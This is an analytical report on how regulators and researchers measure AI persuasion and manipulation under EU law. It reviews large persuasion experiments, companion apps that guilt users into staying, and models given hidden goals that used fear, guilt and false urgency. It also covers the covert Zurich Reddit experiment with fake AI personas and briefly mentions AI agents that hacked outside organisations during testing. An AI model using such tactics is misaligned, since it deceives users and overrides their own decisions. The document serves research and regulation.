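*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained powers in August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict access to them, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. Because that investigation concerns the escape of models from testing, it gives little indication of how authorities will apply the bans on manipulation or scoring.

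The procedure for those fines was unfinished in October 2026. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft under which any of six kinds of investigative step would restart a five-year time limit, up to a maximum of ten years. Long time limits help investigators with complicated cases, but a company might wait a decade to learn whether it had broken the law.

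Authorities have punished similar practices under data protection law. In 2022 Hungary's regulator fined a bank 250 million forints for using AI to assess the emotions of customers who called. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database from billions of photos of faces. Neither regulator had to prove that any customer or person in a photo was worse off.

### Wording, staffing and newness

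The lack of known decisions under the manipulation ban is weak evidence for Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's prediction that the harm requirement would make it ineffective, because there are also no known decisions under the bans without a harm requirement. If that requirement were the main obstacle, there would probably be at least a few cases about emotion recognition at work, where an inspector has much less to prove.

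The delay is partly because the bans are new, and authorities needed staff and instructions before they could inspect anyone. *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker*, from Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, explains the manipulation ban condition by condition, but it dates from October 2025, two months after enforcement began. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on how much evidence of causation is enough, so the first regulator to bring a manipulation case risks losing it over a standard nobody could have predicted.

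Data protection authorities moved faster. France's authority fined Google €50 million in January 2019, eight months after the General Data Protection Regulation began to apply. But that authority had existed since the 1970s and already knew the companies it supervised, while many of the AI Act's authorities are new to this work.

Denmark also shows how uneven the preparation has been. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) says that the country's supplementary law so far covers only enforcement of Article 5. Other duties, including telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, began to apply in August 2026, but Denmark had not yet named a supervisor for them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Governments can fix such gaps with a budget and a short amendment.

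The manipulation ban's wording creates obstacles to enforcement that more inspectors would not remove. Access to companies' experiments would help an authority prove causation and harm, but only lawmakers can change what it has to prove. They could, for example, adopt the consumer-law test and lower the maximum fine to match.

The enforcement record will be more informative once authorities have had a few years to work. If they then regularly punish employers for inferring emotions but never punish anyone for manipulation, the wording of the bans will be the more likely explanation for the difference. Authorities may also prefer a law that is easier to enforce. If an app tricks customers into buying overpriced insurance, for example, an authority could spend two years proving significant harm under the AI Act, or ask its consumer protection colleagues to prove that the trick was likely to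 work.

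## Evaluating AI persuasion by its effects

To show what people would have decided without an AI system, regulators can draw on several very large randomised experiments on AI persuasion. A harm-based rule depends on how a system affected people's beliefs, what they then chose, and whether they ended up worse off. The experiments provide much evidence about beliefs, some about choices, and almost none about welfare.

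### How the experiments work

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people that their city should ban cars from its centre. They ask 2,000 volunteers to rate their support for the ban from 0 to 100, then assign half of them at random to a chatbot that argues for it. The other half, the control group, chat with the same model about holidays. Afterwards everyone rates their support again. If average support rises from 40 to 52 in the first group and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 10 points, because support would have risen by 2 points anyway.

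Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance differences, so the researchers can attribute the 10 points to the conversation. The first rating makes the estimate more precise and lets the researchers separately analyze people who already opposed the ban. But it may reveal what the study is about, and some people may then give the answer they think the researchers want. A follow-up survey weeks later partly checks for this, since people have less reason to keep up a polite answer. It also shows whether the effect lasts, if the people who return resemble those who drop out.

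The result also depends on what the control group does. If the control group chats about holidays, the result measures the effect of the whole persuasive conversation, including any useful information in it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, instead compared chatbot users with a control group that read cards containing one-sided arguments, so its results measure how much more effect a chatbot has than reading. Neither comparison separates manipulation from honest argument, because a chatbot might have more effect than the cards simply by answering people's questions.

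### Changing political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in the average condition, moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

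Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models to see what makes them persuasive. Models given ten times as much computing power in initial training were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. Giving the model personal information about the user added only 0.4 points on average.

The small effect of personal information seems to conflict with the results in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025). In that experiment, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received sociodemographic data about the participant. When one side was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 with personal data beat the human opponents 64.4% of the time. The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports that GPT-4's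 advantage without personal data was smaller and could have been due to chance.

One result is statistically significant and the other is not, but this does not prove that personal data made the difference. The 2025 experiments in *Science* tested this directly by comparing personalised and unpersonalised AI, and had far more participants. They provide stronger evidence, and suggest that personalisation adds little, at least to political argument. A rule based only on the size of the effect would therefore treat close targeting of someone's weaknesses, which particularly worries Susser and colleagues, as little worse than a general appeal.

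In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They found larger effects on people's preferences than researchers typically find for video advertisements. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This makes the effect in a real campaign harder to predict, but it also means that a large effect does not require hidden influence.

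*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

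The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

AI can also persuade people aloud. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) studied voice conversations and found that every AI condition shifted opinions relative to the control group. The shift was about 1 point in the "not far enough" condition and about 0.4 points in the "too far" condition, on a scale from −5 to 5.

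### More claims and more errors

The models in the 2025 experiments were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with claims that a fact-checker could examine. Models told to use information were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. Other techniques, such as appealing to the user's moral values, were less effective.

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked 466,769 of these claims, mostly with another AI model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. They rated 81% of the claims accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use information. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% (roughly seven)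 were inaccurate. The average was under 6 claims, of which 16% (roughly one) were inaccurate.

The errors do not seem to help the models persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A company could therefore try to make a model more truthful without assuming this would make it less convincing.

Users can't be relied on to notice inaccurate claims. In the 2026 comparison with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. We therefore can't tell from the size of an effect whether the model told the truth, which is one of the factors the Commission considers when distinguishing persuasion from manipulation.

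### How long the effects last

Follow-up surveys show that most of the effect disappears, although some of it can last for months.

| Study | What the AI tried to change | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinions | 1 month | 36–42% of the first effect |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Choice of candidate | More than 1 month | About a third |
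| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinions | 5–10 months | 1.9 points out of 12.9 |
| The same study | Donations to charity | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

The figure for Lin and colleagues comes from a published summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

It matters less that a persuasive effect fades if people have already acted on it. A voter persuaded by a chatbot on the eve of an election cannot take back her vote a month later, even if she has returned to her old opinion. Nor can a patient persuaded to refuse an operation he needed that week undo the refusal by changing his mind later.

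These studies may also underestimate the influence of a chatbot that someone uses every day. *Talk2AI* (2026), a research dataset of conversations, criticises the usual focus on one conversation followed immediately by a survey. Its participants discussed the same topic with the same model over four weeks. Researchers do not yet know whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen an effect. A regulator who relied on studies of single conversations could therefore miss the gradual harm that worried Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius.

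### What people do afterwards

Agreeing with a chatbot is easier than acting on its advice. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured action using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address and completed the form. Among 14,779 adults in the UK, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

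The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most petition signatures. Arguing with information was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined several methods. One explanation is that the AI mainly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with the petition but got signatures mainly from people who already agreed with it.

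Hackenburg and colleagues report correlations between effects on opinions and effects on conduct of 0.05 across 15 conditions and 0.18 across the eight strategies. With so few conditions, these estimates are imprecise, and the first is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Even so, a regulator cannot assume that a system with little effect on opinions has little effect on conduct. For example, an app could leave a gambler's opinion of gambling unchanged and still get him to place another bet.

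The comparison between AI and professional canvassers also measured real donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for talking to a canvasser. Few people would call the donors victims, even though they ended up with less money. They presumably wanted to help the charity, and the AI was instructed to use concrete facts about what donations achieve.

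Akbulut and colleagues studied choices that could leave people worse off. Their 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In the investment task, people divided imaginary capital between a safe fund and a risky one while the AI promoted one of the funds. Participants could then stake a small bonus on their choice.

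Akbulut and colleagues found the largest effects in finance and the smallest in health. In one version of the health task, the AI strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. The results also varied by country, especially between India and the other two countries. A company that had tested its model only on British voters therefore could not conclude that the model was safe for Indian investors.

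### When a changed belief does harm

Suppose two chatbots each convince people that a different wild mushroom is good to eat, raising average confidence among 1,000 users by 10 points. One mushroom is delicious and the other is poisonous. A survey would show the same effect for both chatbots, even though one of them may kill its users. Evaluators need to know whether the new belief is true and what people do because of it before they can judge whether a persuasive effect is good or bad.

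The average also doesn't show how many people are in danger. An increase of 10 points could mean that all 1,000 users became slightly more confident and none of them picked a mushroom. It could also mean that 100 users went from complete disbelief to certainty while the other 900 did not change. The second result is far more likely to put someone in hospital, so it helps to know how many people changed sides. Hackenburg and colleagues report that in the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, 48% of those who initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it.

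Persuasion can also correct mistakes. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that talking to an AI model can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, and they measured the effect up to two months later. Luettgau and colleagues found in 2026 that conversational AI increases people's political knowledge as effectively as internet searches do. But Costello and colleagues also found in 2026 that AI can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. A law that limited how far an AI system could change people's beliefs would prevent it from correcting them as well as from deceiving them.

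Many political questions, unlike the mushroom case, have no right answer. For these, *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, ordinary citizens receive balanced information about an issue and discuss it before giving their opinion. The benchmark's experiment covers six models and 12 topics, and compares the changes in opinion after an AI conversation with those in earlier deliberative polls. If the changes are similar, that is some reason to think the AI helped people reach a considered view. This standard concerns autonomy more than harm, because it is about what people would think after careful discussion rather than how their lives go.

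Researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm, so Akbulut and colleagues used fictional funds, supplements and charities in their study. They treated changes in belief and small commitments of money as stand-ins for harmful outcomes. They accept that this falls short of the significant harm that the EU manipulation ban requires, but argue that slight harm to individuals may add up to large harm to society.

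Regulators could close part of the gap by combining an experiment with other evidence. Suppose a trial shows that an insurer's chatbot persuades 3% of customers to give up flood cover they would otherwise have kept. If one uninsured home in 200 floods each year, with average damage of €40,000, then among 100,000 customers, 3,000 would give up their cover and about 15 of them would be flooded each year, losing about €600,000 in total. The premiums saved by the other customers would not compensate them. An authority could act on this estimate before the floods happened.

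But the authority would still have to show that the chatbot used a prohibited technique, and an accurate explanation of the risk would not count as one. Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often the model used manipulative tactics, which they regard as harmful even if no one changes their mind.

### Where developers set the threshold

AI companies decide for themselves how persuasive a model has to be before they treat it as dangerous. OpenAI's framework used to include persuasion as one of four tracked categories of risk, along with cybersecurity, weapons threats and model autonomy. At the highest level of concern, a model's content would be "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their natural interest, a definition Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. This threshold concerned behaviour and was far above anything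 in the published experiments.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* omits persuasion from both the risks that the company tracks and those it intends to study further. OpenAI now reserves the framework for severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To be tracked, a risk must also be plausible, measurable and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet these criteria.

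Such a demanding definition excludes almost any harm made up of small losses. If a chatbot cost every person on Earth $3, the total would be about $25 billion, well short of OpenAI's threshold. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. The criterion about remedies is also debatable because, although most changes of opinion fade, a country cannot easily rerun an election.

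In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it sets a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google doesn't specify how large the change must be or how many people it must affect, and calls the threshold exploratory because the research is at an early stage.

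The April 2026 version also introduced lower levels for risks that are significant but not severe. Google set these levels for weapons and for models that might escape human control, but not for manipulation. It recommends only moderate protection against the theft of highly manipulative models, because it expects that their harm will spread more slowly and that society will have time to defend itself.

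When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it may consider that other companies already offer equally capable models with weak safeguards. This makes sense on a harm-based view, since releasing one more such model might add little harm. Someone who objects to manipulation because it disrespects people would reject this reasoning, because manipulation is no less disrespectful when other companies' models also make it possible.

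The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, gives companies less choice about which risks to examine. Signing it is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers that follow its safety chapter must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They must then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and reduce the risk if it is unacceptable, though the code lets them decide what is acceptable. A company that removed persuasion from its own list of severe risks, as OpenAI did, could still have to assess manipulation under the code. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the code, like Article 5, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

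The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but models trained with far fewer can be persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to pick the most persuasive replies from a version of Meta's Llama trained with less than a tenth of that amount. This raised the Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A company that built such a system would probably have no duties under the safety chapter, although the manipulation ban would still apply to how the company used it.

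## Evaluating AI persuasion by its methods

Someone who objects to manipulation on grounds of dignity or autonomy needs a different test, because manipulation can wrong people without changing their minds or leaving them worse off. Evaluators can list the tactics they object to, then read a system's conversations and count how often it uses them, whether or not they work.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguished two kinds of harm that evaluators might look for. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from an influence, such as money lost on a bad investment. Process harm occurs when the influence itself reduces a person's ability to decide for themselves. They ranked persuasive techniques by their risk of process harm so that developers would know which to tackle first. They ranked gaslighting,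 which destabilises someone's sense of reality, high and personalisation low, although personalisation can make deception more effective.

The term "process harm" is slightly misleading, because a process harm can be a wrong that harms no one, and supporters of harm-based bans would not accept such a wrong as a reason for a ban.

### From a list of tactics to a rate

Akbulut and colleagues chose eight tactics after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics:

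- appealing to guilt
- appealing to fear by exaggerating or inventing dangers
- maligning an out-group
- making people doubt those around them, including institutions such as the media
- making people doubt their own perception
- making false promises
- pressing people to conform
- creating false urgency or scarcity.

Other lists include inventing facts and faking authority. Someone reading a transcript can recognise a guilt trip, but cannot tell that a shopping assistant favours the brands that pay its owner. To find a hidden aim, an inspector needs to see the system's instructions or the objective its developers trained it to pursue. Franklin and colleagues propose checking whether influencing people increases the reward a system receives in training. A companion app trained to prolong conversations would have an incentive to influence its users. An inspector who suspects that a system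 exploits a user's known weakness also needs to see what information the system had about that user.

Raters then mark which tactics each reply contains. To find out whether they apply the list in the same way, evaluators give several raters the same replies and calculate how well they agree. The raw percentage can mislead if a tactic is rare. Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 100 replies and give the same verdict on 90. If they had flagged replies at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because most replies go unflagged. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

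kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. People read too slowly to rate many thousands of conversations, so evaluators often use a language model and compare a sample of its ratings with human ones. They then report how many replies or conversations contain a tactic.

### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

AI companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and most earn more if people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

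Two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. A chatbot might suggest that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something worth staying for, imply that leaving would hurt it, press for an answer, ignore the goodbye, or write as though the user needed its permission to leave.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
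| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average without Flourish, a wellbeing app, was 37.4%. Flourish's result suggests that a companion app can work without these tactics. Agreement between the raters was at least 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they had developed the categories together from the same replies, so outside raters might agree less.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. After the neutral reply, they sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted to add one more thing before they went, they sent 3.6 and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed, but enjoyment did not.

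Judged by its effects, the tactic does people very little harm. Even a delay of 82 seconds every day would add up to about eight hours a year. The objection from autonomy is that the chatbot works against a decision the user has just announced, and does so by provoking a reaction instead of offering a reason to stay.

Complaints are a poor guide to which methods a company uses. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated it. Their average intention to stop using the app was 74 out of 100 when the chatbot had "grabbed" the user by the arm, compared with 46 after a neutral reply. The promise of one more thing, the tactic that kept people longest, was among the least risky for the company. The average after it was 43, not significantly different from neutral, although people did recognise the message as more manipulative when researchers asked.

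### How often models manipulate and how well it works

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics, which they call its propensity, separately from its success in changing beliefs and behaviour, which they call its efficacy. They told Gemini 3 Pro to use the tactics with some participants. With others, they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one tactic when it was told to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it had only the goal. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt.

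If 8.8% of replies contain one of these tactics, the share of conversations that contain one could be much higher. For conversations with five replies, it would be about 37% if the tactics were scattered at random (1 − 0.912⁵), and lower if they were concentrated in a few conversations. Companies that publish such rates should therefore state whether they are counting replies or conversations.

The model gave more than three times as many manipulative replies when instructed to manipulate as when given only a goal, but this made little difference to policy opinions. Among people who initially opposed the model's position, about 49% changed sides with the instructions and 46% without them, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The instructions made a larger difference in the conversations about food supplements, where 55% switched preference compared with 41%, but the researchers counted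 tactics only in the policy conversations.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on people and institutions. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Even so, a regulator cannot use how often a model uses these tactics as a measure of how many people's minds it changes, or the reverse, because a model may do much of one and little of the other.

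The rates depend on the language model that did the rating. It agreed with outside experts on 94.8% of clear examples. On a harder set, mostly borderline replies that an earlier version of the model had flagged, it matched human raters only 57.3% of the time. Experts who reviewed a few of these hard cases agreed with the model slightly more than chance would predict (0.15, where 0 is chance) and with ordinary raters no more than chance would predict (−0.05). The figures of 30.3% and 8.8% are therefore more reliable as a comparison than as exact rates.

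Using simulated users may also raise the measured rate of manipulation. When a language model played the participant, the share of manipulative replies rose to 64.5% when the AI was instructed to manipulate and to 22.3% when it was given only a goal. The companion-app audit also used simulated users, so its percentages may not match what real users experience.

### Newer audits

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) compared 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, including advice about purchases and life plans. GPT-4o played the user, and a GPT-4o judge scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, such as false urgency, flattery and emotional blackmail. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower although it is about as capable, so a more capable model is not necessarily more manipulative.

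A total score can hide the most important differences, because a model that flatters everyone a little may score the same as one that occasionally blackmails people. Yue and colleagues found that faked authority and invented facts were rare but were linked to some of the steepest falls in the simulated users' resistance. Whether real people would react the same way is uncertain.

Other researchers are building tools that show users which tactics a chatbot is using. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a prototype that highlights manipulative language in a chatbot's replies, explains the tactic and keeps a running count of flagged replies, tactics and hidden incentives. These warnings could restore some of users' autonomy by letting them recognise the influence and discount it.

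*AI Watchdog* (2026) presents tools of this kind. Its raters judged 150 replies, 51 of which were scripted to be manipulative. They agreed well (a kappa of 0.78), and each wrongly flagged only 2 of the 99 neutral replies. However, scripted manipulation is probably easier to recognise than unscripted manipulation.

All these audits examine one reply or one conversation at a time. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) warns that a chatbot could worsen someone's mental health over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. A test of methods would also miss the problem if no single message contained a listed tactic.

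### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted more than 1,500 AI-written comments from 34 accounts. For some comments, language models first inferred the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

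Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent.

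Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later used a language model to look for tactics in 1,532 of the comments. They found that 42.9% adopted an identity and 64.7% appealed to personal experience. A first-person claim to have survived an assault or worked as a counsellor was false, however good the argument, because software wrote the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed also counted mental shortcuts, such as treating a vivid case as evidence of how common something is, but people use these in honest arguments too.

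The researchers defended the experiment by saying that the subject was important, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that telling users would have made the study unfeasible. The university formally warned the lead researcher but called the risks minimal. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the researchers decided not to publish their results.

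Critics did allege harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, pointed to the users' reaction, and Sara Gilbert, a research director at Cornell, asked whether people would still trust that they were arguing with humans. These harms are real, but they arose largely because the forum's moderators revealed the experiment. If they were the only objection, it would follow that the researchers should have hidden the experiment better.

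Autonomy better explains what was wrong with the experiment. The users had invited persuasion, so changing their minds did not wrong them. But people give weight to a rape survivor's comment partly because the writer seems to have lived through the experience, so the false identity distorted their judgement. The experiment also resembles Kant's false promise. By the researchers' own account, the method depended on people not knowing about it, so nobody could refuse.

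Consent matters here even if the risk was small. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explains that people who take part in a study provide a service, so researchers have to tell them about even low risks. On this view, the researchers took a service that people had not agreed to provide.

Another experiment shows how much consent changes the assessment. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued for conspiracy theories, which may be riskier than ordinary debate. But the participants consented, knew they were talking to an AI and had read a warning that the information might be inaccurate. Everyone the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy received corrections before leaving. An evaluator of methods would find this experiment far more acceptable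 than the one on Reddit, even though its possible outcomes might be more worrying.

Asking for consent would have limited the research, because an experiment that warns participants cannot show how people react to an AI they believe is human. The Zurich researchers could still have approached the moderators first. The university's ethics committee now intends to coordinate with online communities before such experiments, according to SWI swissinfo.ch. The EU manipulation ban would do little to help users in a similar case, because it covers only manipulation that meets a threshold of harm.

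### A savings adviser with false deadlines

The following example and its figures are invented. A bank gives 10,000 customers, chosen at random from 20,000, one chat each with a savings chatbot. After a year, they have saved an average of €600 more than the others, and no group of customers is worse off. Graders find false urgency in 9% of the chats, in which the chatbot claimed that a good interest rate would end at midnight although the bank planned to keep it for months.

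The chatbot is a success in its effects, since its users have saved €6 million more in total. The EU manipulation ban does not apply because significant harm is unlikely. But judged by its methods, the chatbot wronged 900 customers by giving them a false reason to decide that night. On a dignity-based view, their extra savings do not excuse this, just as the borrower's lottery win does not excuse a false promise to repay.

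The bank could measure the effect of the false deadlines by testing the same chatbot without them. Suppose the honest version raises savings by €580. The deadlines then account for €20 per customer, or about €222 for each of the 900 who saw one. Someone who counts only effects has a reason to keep them. Someone who treats autonomy as one interest among others might accept a lie that saved a customer from ruin, but would find it hard to defend this one, because the honest chatbot does almost as well.

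The graders may also misjudge some chats. If they flag 2% of honest chats by mistake and miss a tenth of the dishonest ones, a measured rate of 9% means that about 8% of chats are dishonest. Dignity gives no reason to tolerate even a 1% rate, since each deceived customer has a separate complaint. But a regulator might need a threshold for opening a case, because a measured rate of 2% could consist entirely of grading errors.

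The blacklist in EU consumer law already bans false deadlines because they are deceptive, whether or not they cause harm. A chatbot that honestly recommended a risky investment would pass a similar test of its methods, even if the person it convinced lost their savings.

### The objection that tactic lists contain moral judgements

People may disagree about what counts as a manipulative tactic, so counting tactics is less objective than it looks. Akbulut and colleagues define maligning partly as blaming a group "unfairly", and appeals to fear as provoking "excessive" negative emotions. If a chatbot blames landlords for high rents, a rater has to decide whether landlords deserve the blame. A charity that makes people feel guilty about ignoring a famine may be telling them something true and important.

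The companion-app study raises the same problem. The most common tactic, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, appeared in about a third of the manipulative replies. One example was "You're leaving already?", which friends often say to each other. Excluding this tactic would lower the average for the five apps from 37.4% to between 25% and 27%, depending on how many of the replies that used it also used another tactic.

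Raters agree much more about some tactics than others. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three researchers rated 24 responses from AI systems that helped with creative work. They agreed fairly well about when the AI policed the user's tone, but hardly at all about when it flattered the user, though they thought flattery was common.

| Study | What raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
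| De Freitas and colleagues | Replies to goodbyes | 0.91 to 1 |
| *AI Watchdog* | Scripted manipulation | 0.78 |
| *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* | Tone policing | 0.63 |
| *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* | Flattery | 0.11 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Hard cases, experts and model grader | 0.15 |

Supporters of tactic lists can reply that clearer definitions help raters agree. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026), annotators looked for manipulative designs used by data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Their agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.52 to 0.74 on a second batch after they clarified the borderline cases. Companies need this consistency to know what a law forbids. But raters could all agree that every appeal to guilt is manipulative and still be wrong.

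Some tactics raise little dispute because they rely on claims that can be checked. An inspector can compare a bank's stated deadline with its actual plans, and an AI system's claim to be a rape survivor is false. The definitions still need care. Akbulut and colleagues define false urgency as pressing people to decide by emphasising limited time or creating a sense of scarcity, which, taken literally, would cover a truthful warning that tax returns are due on Friday.

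Tests of effects also involve moral judgements, since someone has to decide which changes leave a person worse off. The need for such judgements is therefore not a general reason to prefer testing effects over testing methods, but it does matter for how people use a list of methods. A developer can count appeals to guilt to compare two versions of a model, because a questionable definition does little damage there. But a legislature that imposed heavy fines based on the same count would be punishing companies over a moral disagreement.

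Lawmakers who want to ban persuasion methods would do better to start with those that inspectors can check against facts, such as false deadlines and false identities. Such a ban would miss the companion apps' most effective tactic, promising to say one more thing, because the promise isn't false if the chatbot then says it.
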